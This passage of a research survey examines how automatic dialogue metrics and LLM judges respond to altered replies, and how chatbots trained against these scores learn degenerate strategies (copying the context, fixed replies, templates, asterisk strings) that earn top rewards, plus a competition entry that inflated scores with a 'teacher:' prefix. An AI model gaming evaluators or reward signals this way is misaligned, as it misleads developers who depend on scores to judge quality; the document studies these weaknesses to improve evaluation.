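where **r̂** is the vector of the reply being scored, and **a** and b are the same for every candidate. The scores of two replies differ by **a**ᵀ(**r̂**<sub>1</sub> − **r̂**<sub>2</sub>), which is small if the vectors lie close together. The conicity of 200,000 of ADEM's reply vectors was 0.59, whereas that many vectors pointing in unrelated directions would have a conicity near 0. Sai and colleagues blame the formula, because models that multiply vectors together tend to pack them closely. The formula alone doesn't limit the range, though, since a larger **a** would spread the scores out. ADEM's training probably contributed. Minimising squared error pushes a model to guess near the average whenever it can't tell good replies from bad ones.

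ADEM can give higher scores, but to the wrong replies. The researchers searched about 470,000 tweets for the one that ADEM scored highest in each context. ADEM gave these tweets an average score of 3.93, while people gave a sample of them an average of 1.9.

### Word order and missing words

DEB's developers ran a similar test in 2020 on the good replies in DailyDialog++. They counted how many altered replies each metric still accepted, treating any score above 0.5 as acceptance.

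| Alteration | DEB | RUBER-Large | BERT+DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 81.7% | 93.5% |
| Word order reversed | 60.0% | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| Words shuffled | 69.3% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Only nouns kept | 60.1% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| Punctuation removed | 86.4% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Common words removed | 85.8% | 73.6% | 29.3% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 81.2% | 70.8% | 91.1% |

DEB handles missing punctuation well, but it accepts 60% of replies whose words are in reverse order. The wrong replies in its training were ordinary sentences taken at random from other conversations, so training did little to teach it to reject garbled sentences. A reversed reply also keeps all its topic words, which make it look relevant to a metric trained this way.

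BERT+DNN rejects every reply reduced to nouns, but it also rejects 71% of replies that have lost only their common words. In Sai and colleagues' test, people still gave such replies 4.2 out of 5. BERT+DNN seems to penalize the absence of words like "the" and "is" whether or not the reply still makes sense. Its scores for replies without common words had a correlation of only 0.06 with human ratings, compared with 0.58 for DEB and 0.56 for RUBER-Large.

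Acceptance rates can also fail to show that a metric is sensitive to damage. If altering a reply lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.55, the reply still counts as accepted. This matters less for DEB, which scores most replies close to 0 or 1, than for metrics that spread their scores more evenly.

### Twelve alterations with stated expectations

Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, moved from scrambling words to imitating faults that dialogue systems make. In one conversation, a witness says he saw a man come into a bank with a gun, and someone asks whether he saw the man's face. The altered reply is "I did not see a man come in with a gun."

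The researchers made twelve kinds of alteration and decided in advance how a good metric should respond to each. Most alterations should lower the score. Paraphrasing a reply naturally or replacing a pronoun with the name it refers to should leave the score about the same. Some single-word swaps may or may not make a reply worse, so for these the score just shouldn't rise. The error rate is the share of cases in which a metric didn't respond as expected, ignoring score changes too small to pass a significance test.

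The table gives error rates for three metrics. DialogRPT was trained on reactions on Reddit. The coherence metric uses the likelihood of the reply under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on DailyDialog. The satisfaction metric is a BERT classifier that predicts user satisfaction with a task-oriented conversation, such as a booking. The satisfaction metric was tested on a task-oriented corpus, and the other two on DailyDialog.

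| Alteration | Expected score | DialogRPT | GPT-2 coherence | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random utterance instead of the reply | Lower | 30% | 46% | 98% |
| Contradiction | Lower | 78% | 26% | 97% |
| Earlier answer repeated before the reply | Lower | 98% | 1% | 100% |
| Words or phrases repeated | Lower | 86% | 2% | 100% |
| Generic or recycled reply | Lower | 48% | 78% | 98% |
| Natural paraphrase | Same | 44% | 87% | 4% |
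| Pronoun replaced by name | Same | 56% | 3% | 1% |

The satisfaction metric looks excellent in the last two rows and useless in the others because it gave almost every reply the same score. Khalid and Lee trace this to the heavily skewed ratings in its training data.

The GPT-2 metric detects nearly all repetition because repeated phrases are improbable text. Its reliance on probability also makes it overrate generic replies such as "I don't have a good answer to that", which are highly probable almost anywhere, and underrate natural paraphrases, which can be less probable than the original. A developer who ran only the repetition tests would have thought this metric nearly faultless.

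DialogRPT seems to reward copying from the context and not to penalize repetition within a reply. When an altered reply began by repeating an earlier answer from the conversation, it usually scored higher than the original, and the two scores were nearly equal in only about one case in six. When an altered reply repeated its own words, it scored about the same as the original more than half the time.

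Khalid and Lee also estimated how much each word added to DialogRPT's score, using Shapley values, which average the effect of a word over many combinations of hidden and visible words. In the bank example, "did not see" got more credit than the rest of the reply. For nearly all the alterations, the altered words together counted at least as much as the originals. Some of this may be an effect of length, because they rescaled the values between a minimum and a maximum and then added them up. An alteration that adds words can therefore get a larger total even if no single word matters more.

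In a manual check of 250 altered conversations, 84% had been altered as intended, so even a perfect metric could show an error rate of around 16%. Each figure in the table is also based on only 100 altered replies. The failures near 100% are clear, but differences of a few points mean little. Khalid and Lee expect USR, ADEM and RUBER to have similar problems, though they didn't test them.

### Counting only large drops

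Zhang and colleagues used Khalid and Lee's altered replies from DailyDialog and PersonaChat in their 2023 study of language models as judges. They compared the judge's score q for the original reply with its score p for the altered one, and counted a detection only if the score fell by more than a threshold θ:

y = 1 if q − p > θ, and 0 otherwise

R = (1/N) Σ y

N is the number of pairs, and R is the robustness ratio, where higher is better. The threshold was 0.3 for random replies and 0.2 for the other alterations of single replies. The table gives R for four of the seven judges, all from 2023.

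| Alteration | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Tulu-13B | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 62.3% | 39.1% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Contradiction | 52.9% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| Names replaced | 39.1% | 16.0% | 27.4% | 33.7% |
| Unnatural synonyms | 30.7% | 45.1% | 18.2% | 6.5% |
| Words repeated | 12.7% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Average of eight tests | 40.1% | 22.5% | 25.8% | 25.7% |

ChatGPT and PaLM 2 had almost the same average correlation with quality ratings of ordinary replies (0.55 and 0.54), yet PaLM 2 detected nearly twice as many alterations. None of the seven judges detected more than 13.9% of the repetitions. This low rate is less concerning because the test used the judges' scores for understandability, and a reply such as "Dogs give me bad allergies bad allergies bad allergies" is clumsy but easy to understand.

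A judge can also rank every pair correctly and still get an R of zero. Here are made-up scores from two judges for three pairs, with θ = 0.2.

| Pair | Judge A, original | Judge A, altered | Drop | Judge B, original | Judge B, altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

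Judge A scores every original above every altered reply but has an R of 0, while judge B gets the third pair badly wrong and has an R of 67%. Doubling the differences between judge A's scores would raise its R to 100% without changing the order of any two replies.

Zhang and colleagues also altered whole conversations from the FED data, 200 times by shuffling the order of the turns and 200 times by replacing an utterance with a random one. Two of the open models, Chimera-13B and WizardLM-13B, had an R of exactly 0 on both tests. But their coherence scores for FED conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.60 and 0.54, so they could distinguish better conversations from worse ones. Altering the conversations probably changed their scores too little to pass the threshold.

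The threshold also applies to two kinds of score. ChatGPT and PaLM 2 give ratings from 1 to 5, while the open models' scores are probabilities of "Yes". Without rescaling, a drop of 0.2 is 5% of the range for ChatGPT and 20% for Tulu-13B. If the ratings are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ChatGPT has to lower its original rating by more than 0.8 points to pass the threshold. Comparing ChatGPT with PaLM 2 is therefore safer than comparing either with the open models.

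Another weakness is that all these alterations were meant to make the replies worse. A judge that gave every reply a random score between 0 and 1 would have an expected R of (1 − θ)²/2, or 32% for θ = 0.2, which is higher than ChatGPT's average. Testing the judges on harmless changes as well would have shown how many detections were noise.

### Repeated context and ties

The 2025 benchmark by Vasselli and colleagues has no threshold and compares only the order of the scores. It includes 20 altered replies for each conversation: three add a speaker tag, seven are stock replies, seven are ungrammatical versions of the gold reply, and three repeat something from the context. One of the last three repeats a supplied fact, which DailyDialog conversations lack, so they get only 19.

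The examples in the table answer the question "What did you want to drink?", for which the gold reply is "I was thinking about getting a soda." The percentages are the altered replies' success rates against UniEval and against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with direct and with weighted scoring.

| Group | Example | UniEval, Topical-Chat | UniEval, DailyDialog | GPT-4o direct, DailyDialog | GPT-4o weighted, DailyDialog |
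|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker tag | "agent:" before the gold reply | 0% | 7% | 27% | 3% |
| Stock reply | I don't know, what do you think? | 0% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Ungrammatical | . soda a getting about thinking was I | 0% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Repeated context | What did you want to drink? | 4% | 76% | 6% | 5% |
| Average | | 1% | 23% | 10% | 3% |

The paper is inconsistent about what these numbers mean. Its methods section defines the success rate as the share of cases in which the gold reply scores higher, so 1 would mean perfect robustness. Its results table labels the figures as attack success and highlights the lowest as the best, and its discussion agrees with the table. This report follows that interpretation, so a higher number means a less robust metric.

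On DailyDialog, UniEval preferred a reply that repeated the last utterance, either alone or in front of the gold reply, 76% of the time, compared with 4% on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that copying is easier to detect when replies are longer, since gold replies average 22.9 tokens on Topical-Chat and 7.8 on DailyDialog. UniEval was also trained on Topical-Chat conversations, and the researchers had to reword or drop some of its questions for DailyDialog, which has no supplied facts. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

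GPT-4o's direct and weighted scores agreed with human ratings about equally well on DailyDialog, but altered replies succeeded three times as often against direct scoring as against weighted scoring. Nearly all of this difference comes from the speaker tags. Without them, the average success rates are about 4% against direct scoring and 3% against weighted scoring.

The main cause is ties, which are common because direct ratings are whole numbers. GPT-4o often gave a tagged reply the same ratings as the original, and the benchmark evidently counts a tie as a success for the altered reply. If weighted scoring gives the original 4.31 and the tagged version 4.29, the judge passes. But a gap of 0.02 is hardly evidence that the judge detected a problem, and it would fail under Zhang and colleagues' threshold. Both rules are valid, since a developer who picks the best of several replies needs the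 right order, while one who rejects replies below a fixed score needs a large enough drop.

The success rate depended heavily on the type of tag. With direct scoring, "teacher:" succeeded against GPT-4o 1% of the time, while "agent:" succeeded 42% of the time. The prompt labelled the speakers Alice and Bob, so the judge may have treated "agent:" as additional formatting.

Other weaknesses shrank from one model to the next. With direct scoring on DailyDialog, a reply that just repeated the previous utterance succeeded 60% of the time against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 41% of the time against the January 2024 version. It succeeded 1% of the time against every GPT-4 model in the study.

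### Whether an altered reply is really worse

All these results depend on the assumption that the altered reply deserves the score the researchers expected, and often it doesn't. Removing punctuation succeeded against GPT-4o 19% of the time with direct scoring, but people in Sai and colleagues' study gave replies without punctuation 4.83 out of 5, so a tie may be correct. Likewise, "I don't know, what do you think?" is a reasonable answer to someone who asks what you want to drink.

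Some alterations leave short replies unchanged, such as shuffling the words of "Thanks" or reducing "Coffee" to its nouns. Some random utterances will also fit by chance, especially since Khalid and Lee took some of them from later in the same conversation.

Negation is the least reliable of these methods. Adding "not" to a reply often produces one that contradicts the original reply but still fits the conversation. If someone asks "Do you like singing?", "I do not" is as good an answer as "I do". This may explain some of the contradictions that ChatGPT missed in 2023, but it can't explain most of them, because PaLM 2 detected five times as many in the same data.

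*BabelJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, creates its labels by degrading good replies and treating the original as the right choice. The paper calls this valid provided that the change strictly lowers quality. The most direct way to check that assumption is to have people rate the altered replies and correlate the metric's scores with those ratings, as DEB's developers did for two of their six alterations. This gives up some of the savings from automatic labeling, but a few hundred ratings are enough to show which alterations actually lower quality.

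### Tests of newer judges

Studies from 2026 more often distinguish changes that damage a response from harmless ones. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the scoring criteria, and separately changes its layout, wording or length while keeping the quality the same. A reliable judge should reverse its verdict when the response breaks the criteria and keep it after the harmless changes.

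*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to make the alterations and another to check them, and discards those that fail. It also runs the judge repeatedly on unaltered items to measure how often the verdict changes by chance. The table shows results for judges that scored 250 MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10. The ranges cover alterations by two language models.

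| Judge | Damage detected | Verdict changed after a harmless change | Verdict changed with no alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 63–65% | 6% | 2–3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 65–69% | 12% | 4–5% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 47–53% | 2–3% | under 1% |

Even the 2026 judges missed about a third of the damage. Gemma's scores were the steadiest, but it also detected the least damage. ADEM had the same problem more severely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna but overreacted twice as often, so the better choice between them depends on whether missing damage or overreacting is worse.

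These rates aren't comparable with those from 2023. In the MT-Bench test, any fall in the score counted as a detection, while a harmless change counted against the judge only if the score moved by more than one point. Small random changes in the score can therefore add detections without adding errors. The test also altered text other than the reply, either by adding a requirement to the user's request that the reply didn't meet or by changing the judge's instructions. Reordering the scoring criteria changed 16% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts and lowered one conversation's score from 9.5 to 2.0. The same judge detected none of the replies that broke a required format.

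A model that judges original answers accurately can still miss damage to them. When Hassell and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge answers to school mathematics problems, at least 96% of its verdicts on the original answers were correct, but it detected only 41% to 55% of the damage.

Small older models can do much worse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one language model wrote two replies to each conversation, one to satisfy a scoring criterion and one to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each reply separately. Over 493 pairs, it got both right in 37.7%, both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two replies the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each reply would give 25%, 25% and 50%. The judge approved 59% of the replies written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it.

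Contradictions are harder to detect when many turns separate the conflicting statements. *SKG-Eval* (2026) reports that judges built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, score fluent short exchanges consistently but often fail to penalise a contradiction late in a long conversation. Tests that alter a single reply in a short context wouldn't reveal this failure.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RankJudge* that altering an existing text makes some tests too easy, because a judge that gets both versions can look for the one difference between them instead of assessing the rest. This objection applies to prompted judges that compare two replies, but not to USR or DEB, which score each reply separately.

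Tang and colleagues generate two separate conversations about the same documents and put a single flaw in one turn of one conversation, such as an invented answer, a needless refusal or a forgotten instruction. In the other conversation, the user creates the same difficulty and the assistant handles it well. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, so a lucky guess about the better conversation isn't enough.

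The researchers tested 21 recent judges and used the results to rate the difficulty of each pair. Human annotators found wrong or doubtful labels among the hardest pairs, so some of the judges' worst apparent failures were mistakes in the test. The researchers removed the hardest pairs.

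## Replies optimised to score well

In most of the tests described so far, a person or a script selected the bad replies without using the metric's scores. A developer who trains a chatbot on a metric's score, or releases whichever version scores highest, is instead selecting for replies that score well, including bad ones.

A search can find bad replies that are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Suppose a metric gives its top score to one bad reply in 10,000. A test with 300 replies has only a 3% chance of including one, while a program that draws 50,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring has a more than 99% chance of drawing at least one. Training on the metric's scores is more efficient than random drawing, because each high score makes similar replies more likely on the next attempt.

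### A chatbot rewarded by the metric

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) searched for replies that a metric would score highly. They trained Facebook's chatbot Blenderbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. Blenderbot writes a reply to a context, and the metric's score for that reply is the reward. If the metric is sound, this training should make the chatbot better.

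Each update moves the chatbot's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(r | c) · A(c, r)

Here π(r | c) is the probability that the chatbot gives reply r in context c. A is the advantage, roughly the score minus the score a second network predicted. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Even a small difference in scores can determine what a chatbot learns in training. Suppose Blenderbot gives a sensible reply 90% of the time and copies the user's last line 10% of the time, and the metric scores these 0.93 and 0.99. The expected score is 0.936, so the sensible reply has an advantage of −0.006 and the copy has one of +0.054. Copying becomes more likely with each round of updates, until almost all of the chatbot's replies are copies.

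The researchers attacked six scores on DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaChat: USR's context score, its fluency score, the full USR, MAUDE, a score from Blenderbot's own language model, and ATT, a metric designed to withstand attacks. Each run had 15 epochs of 500 updates, and they measured the average score on separate test contexts after each epoch. They did ten runs for each of the 18 combinations of score and dataset, and kept the run that scored highest. Keeping the best run is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, since one successful attack is enough, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would go wrong.

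In one plotted run, the chatbot narrowed its output. The average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, while the share of contexts that got the same reply rose from 0 to 94%. The language-model loss fell from about 4 to 0.5. If that loss is an average per token, the typical probability the chatbot gave its own words rose from 2% to 61%.

### Copying, fixed replies and templates

Deriu and colleagues sort the results into three degenerate strategies.

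| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | Copies part of the context, sometimes with small changes | A patient felt fine until an hour ago, and the doctor asks about recent exercise. The chatbot repeats both lines almost word for word. | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Gives the same reply whatever the context | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 13 |
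| Pattern | Fills a fixed template with words from the context | "i'm not sure if i'd like to" … "i'll let you know if i do" | 2 |

USR gave copied medical lines a context score of 0.999 out of 1. MAUDE scored a question about a car 0.99 as a reply to someone who had just mentioned a business meeting. Training a chatbot against full USR produced a template with a gap to fill in. When a customer was being guided through a cash machine's menus, the chatbot filled the gap with words about changing a PIN.

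The label "fixed reply" fits some of the 13 cases only loosely. The chatbot gave one reply 99% of the time when trained against MAUDE on DailyDialog, but its most common reply made up only 1% of its output when it was trained against the language-model score on PersonaChat. The researchers classified the PersonaChat strategy by hand. The most common reply there scored 0.25, while the trained chatbot's replies averaged 0.41, so the label doesn't describe most of what the chatbot had learned.

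### Scores compared with human replies

The researchers measured each strategy by applying it to the test contexts and averaging the scores. They also tested plain copying of the context on every metric, whether or not Blenderbot had learned to do it. They trained their own version of USR for each corpus, and its full score combines only the context and fluency scores.

| Metric | Corpus | Human replies | Learned strategy | Plain copying |
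|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, context score | DailyDialog | 0.928 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.998 |
| | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.891 | 0.994 (parrot) | 0.996 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed) | 0.925 |
| Full USR | DailyDialog | 7.90 | 7.09 (pattern) | 9.43 |
| | EmpatheticDialogues | 7.61 | 7.24 (pattern) | 9.62 |
| | PersonaChat | 7.51 | 7.54 (parrot) | 8.93 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
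| | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.942 | 0.976 (fixed) | 0.935 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.951 | 0.933 (fixed) | 0.898 |

The learned strategy scored higher than human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were the two templates for full USR and the fixed reply for MAUDE on PersonaChat.

The human figures for DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues are uncertain, because on five of the six metrics the paper reports exactly the same averages for human replies as for a retrieval chatbot's replies. One row may have overwritten the other by mistake. The PersonaChat figures don't have this problem.

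Copied replies score so well on USR because its context model was trained to reject only lines from other conversations, and because when its fluency model hides a word in a copied reply, the same word is still visible in the context. On DailyDialog, copied replies scored 0.81 for fluency, compared with 0.41 for human replies.

In the last column of the table, plain copying scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than human replies on full USR on every corpus. This contradicts Deriu and colleagues, who write that full USR seems more immune to the patterns they found. It seemed so because Blenderbot didn't learn to copy that thoroughly. Reinforcement learning often settles on the first strategy that raises the reward and stops exploring, so a search like this gives a minimum estimate of how far a metric's scores can be inflated.

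The two templates also scored low partly because of how the researchers reconstructed them. On EmpatheticDialogues, they filled the gap with a random noun from the context, and the result averaged 7.24. The trained chatbot, which generated its own words, averaged 8.67, well above the human 7.61. On DailyDialog, the chatbot averaged 7.65, still slightly below the human replies.

The paper says that the parrot strategy beat humans by a significant margin on full USR on PersonaChat, but the strategy scored 7.54 and humans scored 7.51. That gap is small, given that the weakest chatbot in the study scored 3.8. The researchers may have meant plain copying, which scored 8.93 and which an appendix table also labels "parrot".

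The metrics' agreement with human ratings did not show any of this. Crowd workers rated 600 to 800 ordinary replies per corpus, and full USR's Spearman correlations with their ratings were 0.56, 0.57 and 0.59. Those are good results for a metric of this period, but USR also gave some of its highest scores to copied text.

### ATT

Four of DialogRPT's developers created ATT (Adversarial Turing Test), a classifier that learns to tell human replies from machine-written ones while a generator is trained to fool it (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*). They trained it on Reddit conversations in alternating phases.

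In the attack phase, the generator gets the classifier's score as its reward, much as Blenderbot did in the later study. The phase ends when the classifier's accuracy drops below a threshold or the generator reaches a maximum number of steps. In the defence phase, the classifier trains on the generator's replies from this round and all earlier ones, so that it still detects old attacks. The generator then restarts from its original state. The researchers found that a generator that had learned to score well with garbled text was hard to steer back to fluent replies.

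Their first attempts ran into the problem that Deriu's team would later exploit. The generator found one pattern that fooled the classifier in most contexts and kept producing it. Gao and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, which tells true replies from random ones, and combined the two scores:

s = √(s<sub>human</sub> × s<sub>relevant</sub>)

A reply that scores 0.9 for sounding human but 0.1 for relevance gets a combined score of 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. After about 30 rounds, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75%.

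The table shows how accurately ATT and a classifier without the adversarial training told human replies from several kinds of machine-made ones.

| Source of the other reply | Without adversarial training | ATT |
|---|---|---|
| A line copied from the context | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| ATT's own generator, most successful attack | 51.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, most likely words | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, words drawn at random by probability | 46.0% | 62.6% |

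Adversarial training helped a lot against the generator and somewhat against GPT-3, whose replies ATT had never trained on. It did not help against copying, which the plain classifier already detected.

When Deriu and colleagues optimised Blenderbot to score well on the ATT metric, Blenderbot converged on fixed replies that scored far higher than its ordinary ones. On DailyDialog and PersonaChat, these were strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words. On EmpatheticDialogues, the reply was a rambling confession of embarrassment.

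| Corpus | Human replies | Plain copying | Fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.120 | 0.054 | 0.731 |
| PersonaChat | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 0.813 |

On PersonaChat, the nonsense string scored more than 300 times as high as human replies. Deriu's team calls ATT the only metric immune to copying. Copied replies do score low, but on two of the corpora ATT scores nearly everything close to zero, including human replies, so the low scores there don't show that it detects copying. The 96.7% accuracy on Reddit is better evidence for the claim.

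ATT was also a poor metric on these corpora before anyone attacked it, correlating with the crowd workers' ratings at 0.15 on DailyDialog, 0.39 on EmpatheticDialogues and −0.10 on PersonaChat. Its training on Reddit may explain this poor performance, and perhaps the successful attacks as well. The classifier was trained only on attacks that its own generator found in Reddit conversations, whereas Blenderbot searched from a different starting point and in different conversations. Another round of training would probably make ATT reject strings of asterisks, but the metric might still not withstand the next search, and Deriu and colleagues write that they know of no remedy.

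### An evaluator that nobody managed to fool

Zhao and colleagues, whose 2020 study re-tested RUBER, also built their own evaluator by training a RoBERTa model on response selection and then on 720 human-rated replies from DailyDialog. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of 90 test replies. They report finding no "magic responses" that always got high scores, whereas the team that tested ADEM the year before had found some.

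Zhao's team report in one sentence that they found no magic reply, and they don't describe a search. The ADEM team had searched about 470,000 tweets, and Deriu's team ran up to 75,000 training updates against each metric on each corpus. If Zhao's team tried a few dozen stock phrases by hand, their result is only weak evidence that either of those searches would also have failed.

The claim also covers only replies that score well in every context. Replies copied from the conversation change with each context, so an evaluator could overrate copying even if no single reply scores well everywhere.

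This evaluator might hold up better than USR because its training covered many kinds of bad reply with low human ratings. The rated replies came from six dialogue models as well as from people, and some were random utterances. But its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of grammar. This is partly justified, since grammar had a limited effect on how appropriate people found a reply in this data (0.37), but garbled text would be an obvious starting point for a search for bad replies that score well. Running the Blenderbot attack on this evaluator would directly test whether it holds up better than USR.

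### Gaming a competition

Developers can exploit a metric without reinforcement learning if a ranking depends on it. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, call robustness against gaming under-researched. The workshop, held in July 2021, recommended metrics that resist developers' attempts to inflate their scores. It also called for competition organisers to promote the best automatic metrics so that more researchers would adopt them, though wider adoption gives developers more reason to game them.

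The BEA 2023 shared task, a competition to write a teacher's next line in an online English lesson, is an example of this. Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023), in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, ranked entries by averaging their ranks on DialogRPT and BERTScore, which compares a reply with the gold reply. They chose these metrics for being well known, easy to install and reproducible. Participants could see their scores on a leaderboard while they were still submitting, and only the top three entries went on to human raters.

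A team from Cornell University submitted the same GPT-4 replies with and without "teacher:" in front of each, so any change in the scores must come from the prefix. According to Vasselli and colleagues, the prefix artificially raised the system's performance by exploiting a weakness in DialogRPT. Although it teaches a student nothing, it could determine which systems people get to evaluate in a competition like this.

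The winning team also used DialogRPT, but only to choose among candidate replies. It generated the candidates with GPT-3.5 using several prompts, filtered them for profanity, and submitted the one with the highest DialogRPT score. This entry came first with the human raters as well. Picking from a short list of sensible replies limits the damage a bad metric can do, because a degenerate reply can't be selected unless it is on the list. However, the result doesn't show that selecting by DialogRPT score helped, since GPT-3.5's other candidates may have been just as good.

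The Cornell team also tried reinforcement learning in *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023). They trained Flan-T5, a small language model, with a reward that was half BERTScore and half DialogRPT's Updown score. The model reached 0.71 on DialogRPT on the validation set, and the researchers suggest that it had managed to "hack the metrics". On the test set, it dropped to 0.34, while GPT-4 scored 0.70 without this training.

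That drop suggests a different problem from the one Deriu's team found, because a reply that fools DialogRPT in any context would also have scored well on the test set. Flan-T5 had more likely learned something specific to the validation conversations, and Hicke and colleagues think it overfitted. They suspect the cause was the way the corpus had been cut into short samples, or a difference between the training and test sets. In either case, the validation score alone would have misled a developer.

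### Constant replies and prompted judges

Hand-written constant replies rarely fool prompted judges, at least in tests from 2025. In the benchmark by Vasselli and colleagues, the average success rate of the seven constant replies ranged from 1% to 14% across judges built on Llama 2, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Repeating the context, the simplest form of the parrot strategy, worked far better on the older judges.

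These rates are averages over seven replies, so an individual reply may have succeeded more often than they suggest. More importantly, the researchers wrote the replies in advance and didn't adjust them to any judge's scores. MAUDE would probably have looked safe in such a test too, since nobody would think to ask about a new car in every conversation until a search had found that it worked. Hassell and colleagues didn't search for high-scoring replies in their 2026 tests either. A low success rate for stock phrases is therefore reassuring for a developer who only wants to score ordinary replies, but it is weak evidence that the same judge is safe to use as a training reward.
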